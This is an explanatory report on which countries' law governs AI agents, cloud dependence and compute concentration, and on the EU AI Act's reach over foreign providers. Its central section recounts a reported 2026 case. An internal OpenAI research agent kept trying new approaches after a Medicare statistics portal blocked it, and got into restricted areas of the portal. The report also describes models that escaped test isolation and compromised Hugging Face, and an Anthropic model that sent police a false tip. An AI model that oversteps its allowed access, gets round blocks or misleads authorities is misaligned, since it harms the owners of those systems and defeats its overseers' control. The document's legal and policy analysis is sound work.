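# Cross-border governance of AI agents, cloud dependence and compute concentration

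## Who controls agents, cloud services and AI chips, and whose law applies

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as browsers, code and other online services. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) studies agents as buyers and sellers, and stresses that an agent acts for a human "principal" and can transact directly in online markets. An agent's developer builds it or the model inside it, and its deployer puts it to use. The developer, the deployer, the user and the machines running the agent may be in four different countries, and a person harmed by its mistake may live in a fifth. Because agents act online, their errors cross borders easily, as Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* points out. Governments have already faced this problem, for example when an OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal.

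States that want to apply their laws to such agents face two older concerns: how much they rely on foreign cloud companies and who has the AI chips.

### The layers under an agent

An agent depends on a stack of equipment and services, much of it owned by others. The bottom layer consists of chips, the specialised processors that do the arithmetic. A data centre houses thousands of them and supplies power, cooling and network links. A cloud service rents out that capacity over the internet, so customers can run software on machines they do not own. The industry calls the few companies that do this worldwide, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hyperscalers. A model, the trained system that turns inputs into outputs, runs on the rented machines, and the agent is a model plus the software that lets it act. The agent also uses the network to reach websites, databases and payment services that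 belong to others.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, define "compute" as the ability of a system, typically a data centre, to perform computational tasks. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

Each layer needs the ones beneath it, and the dependence runs mostly one way. If a cloud company suspends an AI developer's account, the model on those machines stops, and so does every agent that relies on it, whatever law its users live under. If the agent company fails, the data centre only loses a tenant. Lower layers are also slower to replace. A user can switch booking sites in minutes, while a new data centre takes years to build. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) gives some of the physical reasons. A training cluster can need hundreds of megawatts, and power, cooling and network delay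 limit where compute can be moved. The paper also cites export controls, sanctions and platform concentration as evidence that outsiders can cut off access.

This power is blunt, though, because a data-centre operator can switch off a customer but usually cannot tell a room booking from a fraud in the traffic passing through. The agent company can see an individual instruction and refuse only that one. A chip maker has little control over chips it has already sold, so governments that want leverage at the chip layer mostly apply it at the time of sale, through export controls (rules that forbid, or require a licence for, transfers to foreign places or people).

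A data centre's location does not settle who controls it. When a foreign company runs the data centre, the company's home government gains what Richardson and colleagues call a "jurisdictional hook", a legal basis for authority over something otherwise outside its reach. Operators could then keep records for that government, check AI companies' promises about their use of compute, and enforce its rules. Richardson and colleagues caution that actual control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) adds that the location of data can overstate the host country's control, because ownership and supply chains also matter.

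### One booking, from Brazil to Japan

Suppose a user in São Paulo asks an agent to book and pay for an interpreter and a meeting room in Osaka. A US company built the agent and sells access to it. The agent runs in a US hyperscaler's data centre near Dublin. A Japanese firm sells the interpreting and the room hire.

| Step | Who could stop it | Who holds the records | States with a plausible claim |
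|---|---|---|---|
| The user types the request | The user; the agent company, by refusing it or closing the account | The user's device; the agent company | Brazil, United States |
| The model works out a plan in Dublin | The agent company; the hyperscaler | The agent company (instructions and outputs); the hyperscaler (usage and network logs) | Ireland and the EU, United States |
| The agent opens the seller's website | The agent company; the Japanese firm, by blocking it | Each company, for its own side | Japan, Ireland, United States |
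| The agent accepts the seller's terms | The user, if the agent asks for confirmation; the seller, by declining the order | The seller; the agent company | Brazil, Japan |
| The payment goes through | The user's bank, the card network, the seller's bank | Each of the three, for its own leg | Brazil, Japan, the card network's home state |

Different companies hold different parts of the record. The Japanese firm sees an order and perhaps a network address in Ireland, but may never learn that software placed the order. The bank sees an amount and a payee. Only the agent company can easily connect the instruction to everything that followed. That company answers first to American authorities, so a Brazilian investigator would have to request its records. Richardson and colleagues note that the United States and China both have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data wherever it is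 stored.

The problem gets worse if the seller also uses an agent, and that agent passes part of the job to a third agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that no single operator can stop a cascade spreading through infrastructure shared by several organisations, and that organisations that discover incidents internally tend to keep them to themselves.

At the third step, the website's owner may have more control over the agent's access than the user expects. In March 2026 a US district court ordered the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping agent out of Amazon's protected systems. According to *Delegating to Machines*, the user's consent was not enough because a site's owner can bar an agent sent by its own customer. Perplexity appealed the next day. A Japanese court need not follow the US ruling, but the Japanese firm can block the agent by technical means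 without going to court.

The fourth step creates a contract. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, published a Model Law on Automated Contracting that states can adopt for such cases, though it binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under the model law, a contract does not fail merely because no human reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the agent's act is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the accompanying guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the act, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the Osaka booking, this test points to the user, although the US company chose most of the settings. If the agent unexpectedly reserves ten rooms, the order is still initially the user's. An optional article would stop the seller from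 relying on the order if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, this. Whether the user can recover the money from the agent company depends on other law.

Brazil has the most control over the payment step, because the user's bank is there. But the payment reaches the bank only after the purchase has been chosen. CEPA's *Who Controls the AI Shopping Cart* raises the concern that systems built elsewhere may shape what people in Europe buy, even when the money moves over European networks. The same would hold for Brazil.

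### Making rules, judging and enforcing

The last column of the table uses the term "claims" loosely. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014) sets out the three kinds of jurisdiction, or legal authority of a state, that international lawyers distinguish. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make law that applies to particular people or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to bring people or things before a state's courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience or punish disobedience.

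International law is generous with the power to make rules. A state may rely on any of five grounds:

- Territory: the conduct happens inside the country, as the computing does in Ireland. Most lawyers also place effects here, meaning conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect inside the country. Japan could use this ground if the agent damaged the seller's booking system.
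- Nationality of the actor, which gives the United States authority over both the agent company and the hyperscaler.
- Nationality of the victim, which Brazil could invoke if the agent cheated the user.
- Protection of the state itself, for a limited class of offences such as espionage and counterfeiting.
- Universal concern, for a few crimes such as piracy and genocide. No booking will ever qualify.

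Four governments and the EU can therefore each claim some authority over the booking of one meeting room. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) considers how strong a state's link to what it regulates must be. The latest edition of the Restatement, an influential American summary of the law, requires a "genuine connection" but does not define one. Ryngaert doubts that every territorial link is strong enough, and asks whether a payment in US dollars gives the United States authority merely because it clears through an American bank account. The booking raises that question if the Osaka firm charges in dollars, and one could ask the same about a few seconds of computing in Dublin.

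When several states have a genuine link to the same matter, no settled rule decides whose law prevails, and in practice their claims overlap. The 1987 edition of the American summary said international law required a state with a valid ground for jurisdiction to hold back if applying its law would be unreasonable. The 2018 edition treats restraint only as a principle for interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert accepts that too few states have followed the older rule to make it binding custom, but he would derive a softer duty of restraint from general principles such as proportionality and non-intervention.

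A court also needs a link to the defendant. American courts ask whether an absent defendant has "minimum contacts" with the place where the case is brought. A Japanese firm with no American business would therefore have a good defence if it were sued in the US over a room in Osaka, but the US agent company would not have that defence at home.

Enforcement is mainly territorial, according to the society, so the United States may not seize property abroad to satisfy an American judgment, even where it had the right to make the rule and hear the case. Police may investigate or arrest someone in another country only with that country's consent. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1911 that a state may punish someone outside its borders who causes harm within them "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power".

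For agents, the main difficulty is enforcement. Suppose Brazil forbids agents to conclude contracts without a confirming click from the user, and fines the US company for the Osaka booking. The rule is sound, since the user and the effect are both in Brazil. If the company has a Brazilian office or bank account, Brazil can collect the fine. Otherwise, Brazil can order local networks to block the service or local banks to refuse payments to the company, but either measure also hurts Brazilian users. It can also ask for American help. US courts may enforce foreign judgments against assets in the United States, but they have traditionally declined to collect other countries' fines.

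Brazil could also complain to another government. A Just Security article suggests that states arguably owe a duty of care when they let people develop and deploy agents on their territory. That duty would apply to both the United States and Ireland, but according to the article, no central body enforces it.

Ireland is in a better position because it can send officials to the building near Dublin, but the hyperscaler can move the work to another country. The United States can give orders to both companies wherever the machines are.

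### Choosing among the candidate laws

A court that takes the case must still decide which country's law applies, and it may not be its own. For example, a Brazilian judge may have to apply Japanese contract law. The rules for this choice are called private international law, or "conflict of laws". *Private International Law and Artificial Intelligence* describes them as usually domestic or regional, so no single set applies worldwide. Designers face a similar question before any dispute arises. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) want developers to build systems that comply with law, which raises the question of which country's law to follow. The options they list include the law of the place where the servers, the developer, the deployer or user, or the people affected are located. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users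 should choose.

The server's location is the easiest basis for choosing the applicable law to dismiss, because the company picks it, can change it overnight and may split one task among several countries. Older law had already moved away from it. UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007) provides that the location of a party's equipment does not by itself count as its place of business, and treats messages as sent and received where the parties do business. The convention excludes purchases for personal or household use, so it could cover a business trip to Osaka but not a holiday. EU data protection law applies based on the people involved, regardless of where the server is, according to a commentary from the European Association of Private International Law (EAPIL). Some agents may not have a relevant server at all.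 Perplexity argued in the Amazon case that its agent ran entirely on customers' own devices.

One option is to apply the law of the developer's home country. That country rarely changes and is usually public knowledge, and the developer can change how the model behaves. But this option would apply the laws of a few countries to everyone else. It also works poorly when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and then doesn't know who runs it.

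The deployer or user is closer to the act, and applying the law of their country is consistent with how the UN model law attributes an agent's actions. But someone must first decide whether the deployer's or the user's country counts, since the company that offers the agent and the person who instructs it are often in different countries. This approach also favors dishonest people, who can operate from a lenient country or hide their location. Even an honest user may not know which foreign systems the agent will interact with.

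The remaining option is to apply the law of the country where the affected people are. This is the fairest choice for victims and follows the logic of the effects ground, but nobody knows in advance which countries' laws will apply. An agent that publishes a post or a piece of code can affect people in any country, and its operator would have to satisfy the laws of all those countries at once. Those laws differ in basic approach as well as in detail. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) contrasts the EU, which assesses an AI system as a product before it reaches the market, with the United States, which acts against bad conduct afterwards.

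Contracts can settle part of this, because the user and the agent company can name a governing law in their terms of service. But a contract cannot bind a stranger whom the agent harms, and consumer protection rules may override it. In January 2026, the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), the intergovernmental body that would draft a common rule, still considered the basic questions open. *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (HCCH, 2026) lists among them how to locate the parties to an automated contract and which link should determine the governing law when the contract does not name one. The HCCH's secretariat proposed to keep monitoring. For now, the law that governs the Osaka booking may depend on which country's court hears the case.

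### How agents, cloud dependence and compute are connected

A state that cannot compel a foreign operator through its courts must look for something else it can block, usually in the layers below the agent, such as cloud services and chips. That gives an advantage to the countries whose territory or companies hold those layers. Cloud dependence exposes a customer or country to decisions by its provider and the provider's home government if it could not replace that provider quickly and at bearable cost. Compute concentration limits the alternatives, because a few firms, most of them American, own most of the chips that run advanced AI. Agents make a cut-off more serious, since it can now halt the work itself as well as make files unreachable. *AI Agents Across the Atlantic* (Warthon, 2026) counts reliance on foreign-controlled models, cloud infrastructure and data centres among the risks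 of agents themselves. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), which is about cyberattacks, also urges the EU to depend less on American frontier models.

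## An OpenAI agent enters an Australian government system

In June 2026, OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, was running an unreleased model as an agent inside the company when the agent broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government about twelve weeks later. The Osaka booking began with a request from a user in Brazil who wanted something from Japan, but no Australian user, customer or contract was behind this agent's actions.

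### From a research question to a press conference

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the first public account in New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), he said that on 18 June OpenAI's research team had set an internal model to research public spending on medicine over the internet. Tiền Phong's *Lần đầu tiên phát hiện AI tự ý tấn công hệ thống* quotes a company spokesman, in Vietnamese, who described the work as an internal evaluation in which models looked for available statistics to answer questions about Australia. The agent was therefore doing a research task, not taking a hacking test.

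Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. At about 4 or 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in California), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs this portal for the public to look up figures such as spending. The site repeatedly blocked the agent's requests, but the agent kept trying other approaches, and one got it into areas closed to the public.

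OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or left itself a way back in. Albanese gave a similar account but was more guarded about the writing of files, which investigators were still examining.

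OpenAI did not notice the incident at the time. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told no one in Australia for another four weeks. During that time, in early September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the incident by then.

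The notice was emailed to an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. It arrived at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, and staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They began checking the claim on Monday, confirmed the weakness on Tuesday and reported it that day to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, was told at the end of that week, and the Prime Minister's office at the weekend, nine days after the email. Albanese complained with good reason that the notice came late and went to a public mailbox, but the government was responsible for the nine days it took to reach his office.

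Albanese disclosed the breach publicly on 24 September, Australian time, after speaking to Altman. The government was already campaigning at the UN for international controls on AI, and FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026) records that reporters asked the opposition about the coincidence. Albanese explained the timing by saying that officials had needed time to establish the facts. The tabled messages show that government staff were also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

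OpenAI apologised on 29 September for both the incident and its response to it. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) quotes the company's statement, "We are sorry and working to do better in the future". OpenAI said the breach happened while it was training an internal model that lacked the safeguards of its public products, and called it "a new kind of cyber incident". Altman had already conceded to Albanese that there were "issues with protocols", according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI agent 'infiltrated' Australian government website, PM says*. After the apology, Albanese said the company had been constructive and open since the disclosure.

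### One confirmed break-in, and three other systems

Reports disagree about how many Australian systems the agent affected. Albanese's first statement named one, the Medicare portal. Tiền Phong lists three others that he said might also be affected: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, and Victoria's health department. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов'язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Guardian, also counts four but presents them all as confirmed, saying the agent gained access to Services Australia's data "and three other systems". HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which an aggregator compiled from other outlets, counts three government websites.

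Most of the disagreement comes from counting different things. OpenAI's spokesman spoke of activity "related to" several government sites, which includes attempts and perhaps ordinary visits. The tabled documents describe the attempt on the institute's non-public data as unsuccessful, so that system should be counted as targeted but not breached. The evidence best supports a count of one confirmed intrusion, one failed attempt, and two state systems where the public evidence does not show what the agent did. The aggregator's figure may leave out the institute, or it may count the three "other" systems and omit the portal. The government could settle the matter by publishing its full review, which it had not done when it released the recommendations in November.

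### Other agents that left their tests

OpenAI had disclosed a more serious escape in July. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards to measure the full risk. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had instructed them to target it.

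The two incidents call for different precautions. In the Hugging Face case, the test was dangerous by design, and the barrier around it failed. The Medicare agent could not have done its task in a sealed test environment because it needed the open internet. Instead, a person or system had to monitor how it carried out an innocent request. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, argued in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) that tests should examine the methods agents use as well as whether they finish the task.

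Other companies had similar trouble. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party. The author, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, puts the true number above 80 by his own tally, though his firm stands to gain if the problem looks large. In some of Anthropic's cases, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. One Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, and nobody noticed for 72 days. FBC News reports that agents also got into sites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, so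 Australia was not singled out, and being the developer's home country did not protect the United States.

### Why nobody faced charges

In New York, Albanese promised urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, and he expected "legal consequences", but there were none by November. HeadTopics reported that the agent had accessed the data "without breaking any current law", though no court has ruled on that. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) notes that Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked him on 10 November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

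The claim is plausible on the wording of section 478.1 of Australia's federal Criminal Code, which covers unauthorised access to restricted data and unauthorised changes to it. That seems to match what happened. But the prosecution must prove that a person caused the access, intended to cause it, and knew it was unauthorised. An agent is not a person in law, so the prosecution would have to prove that an OpenAI employee or OpenAI itself had that intention and knowledge. OpenAI says its staff asked for public statistics and learned of the intrusion in August.

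The Code allows a court to attribute intention to a company that expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted an offence, and a corporate culture that tolerated such offences can be enough. A prosecutor might argue that a company which gives agents with few safeguards access to the internet, and does not monitor them, has tacitly permitted whatever they do. The July disclosures would strengthen that argument, but it still looks weak, because awareness that agents sometimes misbehave is closer to recklessness than to intention, and section 478.1 requires intention. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, had this gap in mind when he said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

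The Code's computer offences extend to conduct wholly outside Australia if a result of it occurs inside the country, so they would have applied if an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco had deliberately ordered the break-in. The Attorney-General must consent before anyone prosecutes a foreigner for conduct wholly outside the country.

The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime. They did not say that they had examined the facts and found no offence, so the legal question remains open. Their answer also means that, by then, no one had made the referral that Albanese had raised as a possibility in September.

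OpenAI also had no clear duty to notify Australia. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament in October that notifying was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a law requiring it. Australia's existing incident-reporting laws rely on the victim to report. CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* describes duties on operators of certain critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. But an operator can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, and Services Australia learned of this one from OpenAI. Australia also has a Cyber Incident Review Board, which the Department of Home Affairs' *Cyber Incident Review Board established* (2026) announced in May, but its job is to draw lessons from significant incidents without assigning fault.

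### What the government accepted in November

On 10 November the government released and accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review led by the Prime Minister's department. The same day, it announced a separate package of duties for AI companies, which it plans to include in its AI Standards legislation in 2027. News reports often treated the two as one, but the regulator is part of the package and the possible new offence comes from the review.

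Accepting the recommendations also commits the government to less than the headlines suggested. HeadTopics reported that they included "the creation of a criminal offence", but Information Age quotes the text as asking agencies to "consider options to reform the criminal law". *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, uses similarly cautious wording, saying the government should consider making reporting mandatory and explore protections for those who report.

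The announced package is firmer, though it came without draft legislation. It would require developers of the most advanced models to:

- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- keep up with changes in the standards

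Some recommendations address the government's own failings by calling for clearer rules on when agencies should escalate an incident, and for agencies to shut down or isolate systems that do not need an internet connection. These are the only measures Australia can carry out without foreign cooperation, and they would have helped whether the intruder was a stray agent or a criminal.

### Reaching a company in California

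According to Piper Alderman's summary, the duties would apply to frontier AI companies that "wish to operate in Australia". OpenAI has Australian users and, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), is involved in building a large data centre outside Sydney, so it has business there to lose. A developer with no Australian business could run the same test and reach the same portal, but a law based on market access would not cover it. Parliament could instead base the law on effects inside the country, as the Criminal Code already does, but it would have no easy way to enforce it.

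Blocking ChatGPT would not help either, because an internal agent can open a public website even if OpenAI has no Australian customers. Legal duties that begin when a product reaches the Australian market would not have covered the model that entered the portal, because it was not on sale anywhere. The promise of controls "across all stages of development" suggests that the government has recognised this gap.

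Australia has a sound basis for demanding a report of an intrusion into an Australian system, whoever caused it and wherever they were. The effect of a reporting deadline depends on when it starts to run. If it runs from discovery, which is the practical choice, it could have removed at most the last four of the twelve weeks. The first eight passed because OpenAI had not looked. A company cannot report what it has not found, so it could benefit from looking less carefully if it had only a reporting duty. The monitoring duty is therefore needed as well, but the logs that would show a breach of either duty are on the company's machines.

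Developers must also work out whom to tell. A developer whose agents stray into a dozen countries could have to file a dozen reports with different deadlines. Proposals for international incident reporting are meant to solve this problem.

Australia already has "limited use" protections for some incident reports, which restrict how authorities can use information against the company that volunteered it. The parliamentary committee on AI wanted to expand these for frontier AI companies, and the review's fourth recommendation supports a similar approach. This proposal depends the least on Australian power abroad, because it works by reducing the legal risk of reporting. But Australia can only make promises for its own authorities. An American prosecutor or a plaintiff's lawyer in California could still take an interest in a report to Canberra, and a cautious legal department would consider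 that too.

The regulator, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute, could fine a company for failing to report, refusing an independent evaluation or breaching its other duties. An Australian official cannot enter a data centre in Texas and demand to see a model, but evaluators could test one remotely if the company gave them access. If it refused, the regulator's main options would be to fine the company or threaten its Australian business. Like Brazil in the Osaka example, Australia could count on collecting a fine only from assets within its borders. Help from Washington looks unlikely, since President Trump used his own UN speech that week to attack calls to slow AI down.

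The proposed failure-to-prevent-harm offence would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct, if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Unlike under section 478.1, prosecutors would not need to find anyone who intended the break-in. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is liable when an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to stop such payments.

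It is far from certain that the offence would have applied to OpenAI. The agent wrote to a government server, but Albanese called the direct implications "minor", and a court would have to decide whether they amounted to harm. To argue that OpenAI had not taken reasonable steps, the prosecution could point to the missing safeguards and the two months without detection. OpenAI could answer that it searched billions of runs for incidents of this kind and reported what it found, although the report was late and went to the wrong address. There is no established standard for how closely a developer must monitor an agent that is looking up health statistics.

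A conviction would raise the same collection problem as a regulator's fine, unless the offence also applied to individuals. Piper Alderman lists as an open question whether the new regime's penalties will apply to directors or senior officers. Even if they do, extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. In practice, an executive in San Francisco might stop travelling to Australia.

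### Objections to prosecution and to fines

The public objection to criminal liability is mostly economic. HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* warns that threatening AI executives with prison could discourage companies from approving data centres in Australia. The government wants those data centres, partly for the investment and partly to keep advanced models available if a conflict or diplomatic break cuts off services from abroad. Each data centre also gives Australian courts an asset to seize, but companies that have not yet built one can still decide not to, so Australia has the least leverage while it is writing the law.

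A second difficulty is that legal liability could discourage testing. OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion to find out what they could do. If a court treated that choice as a failure to take reasonable steps, the legally safest course for a company would be to test less, and dangerous abilities would then be discovered after release. The drafters could respond by protecting tests that meet a published standard of containment. That would not address ordinary research tasks like the Medicare one, where the agent has to be online.

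Fines can discourage companies from reporting incidents. When the victim is unaware of the incident, as OpenAI's was, a company that keeps quiet will probably never be fined, while one that reports gives the regulator evidence against itself. Limited-use protection is meant to address this problem, which is why Piper Alderman thought it notable that the November announcement left it out. However, the protection could also let a company avoid the consequences of careless testing by sending a prompt email. Penalising failure to report heavily and the incident itself lightly would reduce both problems, provided that unreported incidents are sometimes discovered.

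The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, supports independent testing but asked where the qualified people would come from. The courts, like the regulator, will need such people, because somebody will have to judge whether a foreign developer's precautions were reasonable and will have to rely largely on the developer's own records.

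## The EU AI Act and agents operated from abroad

The European Union already has a law of the kind Australia is planning. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to companies anywhere in the world if they supply AI to the EU or people there use their systems' output. In August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. But legislators wrote most of the Act before capable agents existed, and in July 2026 they postponed the rules that matter most for agents that make decisions about people.

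### How the Act reaches a foreign company

A company's duties under the EU AI Act depend on its role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. Article 2 covers foreign companies in two ways.

One way the EU AI Act applies to foreign companies is through the EU market. A provider that makes an AI system or a general-purpose model available in the EU must comply wherever it is based, even if it charges nothing. An American company that sells agent subscriptions to French customers is therefore covered even if it has no office in Europe.

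The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if someone in the EU uses the output of their AI system. *Recital 22*, in the Act's preamble, explains that a European firm could otherwise avoid the Act by sending its data to a contractor abroad and taking back only the results. The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article requires only actual use. A recital can guide a court but cannot change the article, so a company that did not know its output was going to the EU can argue that the Act does not apply, but it has no clear exemption. The output rule mentions only AI systems, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, read it as covering models too.

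Neither rule would fit an incident like the Medicare break-in if the portal had been French. OpenAI had not released the model, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before release. That exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that running an agent on the open internet counts as such testing. The Commission would still have to show that someone in the EU used the agent's output, and it is odd to call the operator of a hacked website a user.

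A foreign provider of a general-purpose model must appoint a representative in the EU before the model goes on sale there (*Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). The representative keeps the model's documentation and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. *Article 22* of the EU AI Act will require the same of foreign providers of high-risk systems. Friedl (2025) points out that EU data protection and medical device laws already use such representatives, and puts the fine for not appointing one at up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The representative gives the authorities a contact in the EU but need not hold any of the company's money.

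Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024) lists the duties of model providers. They must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute poses "systemic risk", and the Commission can also designate models by decision. Providers of these models must also test them adversarially, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. Developers who follow the voluntary code of practice must assess four risks in every case (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and test a model with the tools it would have as an agent. The preamble to the July amendments states that following the code does not create a presumption of compliance, contrary to what Gardhouse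 and colleagues write, so a company that follows it could still be in breach.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, whichever is higher. For the agents it supervises directly, the AI Office can also impose daily penalties and order a company to give it access. Its officials can inspect systems remotely, but they can enter premises only in the EU.

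### Which duties apply in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's timetable because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Starting date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Applies |
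| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Applies; models already on sale by then have until August 2027 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Applies |
| Commission's power to enforce the model duties | 2 August 2026 | Applies |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Applies; systems already on sale by then had until 2 December |
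| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Applies |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from August 2027 |

The postponement will have effects beyond 2027. A high-risk system put on the market before the high-risk rules apply to it is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, and one lawful sale is enough to exempt later copies of the same model. This gives companies a reason to release a hiring agent in November 2027 instead of January 2028. Developers update agents often, so the exemption may not last long, but companies and authorities will argue over which updates are significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by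 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### A hiring agent built in the United States and run from India

Suppose an American company sells an office agent that can do many kinds of work, but does not sell it in Europe. A recruitment contractor in India subscribes and uses it to rank 400 applicants for a job with a French employer in Lyon. Many applicants claim to speak German. To check, the agent sends their recorded interviews to a language-testing service in Singapore that it found online. The employer receives a ranked list and invites the top ten.

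The American company has put nothing on the EU market, but the output rule covers it because the employer uses the list in Lyon. Hiring is one of the Act's high-risk uses. The risk class depends on the task. AAIF's guide for developers, *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, gives the example of a tool that summarises documents, which changes class when someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants.

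The American company is the provider if it advertised the agent for recruitment, and probably even if it said nothing about recruitment. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if other documents show that such uses are feasible.

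If the company did exclude hiring everywhere, the Act would normally treat the contractor as the new provider because it changed the agent's purpose. The contractor would then have to document and test a system it cannot see inside, and the American company would not have to help. But this rule applies only to systems already on the EU market, and this one was not, so a court might have trouble identifying any provider.

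The contractor is a deployer because it operates the agent. The French employer may also be a deployer if it sets the ranking criteria and can order the contractor to stop, because it then arguably uses the agent under its authority. If it buys a finished shortlist, it is probably not a deployer. Employers who want to avoid a deployer's duties therefore have a reason to stay ignorant of how the ranking works.

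| Party | Likely role | Duties now | Added in December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | Provider | Model duties, if it supplies its own model in the EU; design the agent to tell applicants that it is AI if it writes to them | Risk management, documentation, testing, logs, design for human oversight |
| Indian contractor | Deployer, perhaps provider | Avoid banned practices | Trained human oversight, keeping logs, telling applicants about the system |
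| French employer | Perhaps deployer | Avoid banned practices; data protection law | The same as the contractor, if it is a deployer |
| Singaporean service | Tool supplier | None that is clear | A written agreement with the provider |

Supervision is also split. If the American company built the agent on its own model, the July amendments give the AI Office exclusive authority over the company, while national authorities supervise the contractor and the employer. If the agent runs on another developer's model, national authorities supervise all three. In the first case, a French authority that suspects the American company of a violation must ask the AI Office to act, and the office has four months to reply.

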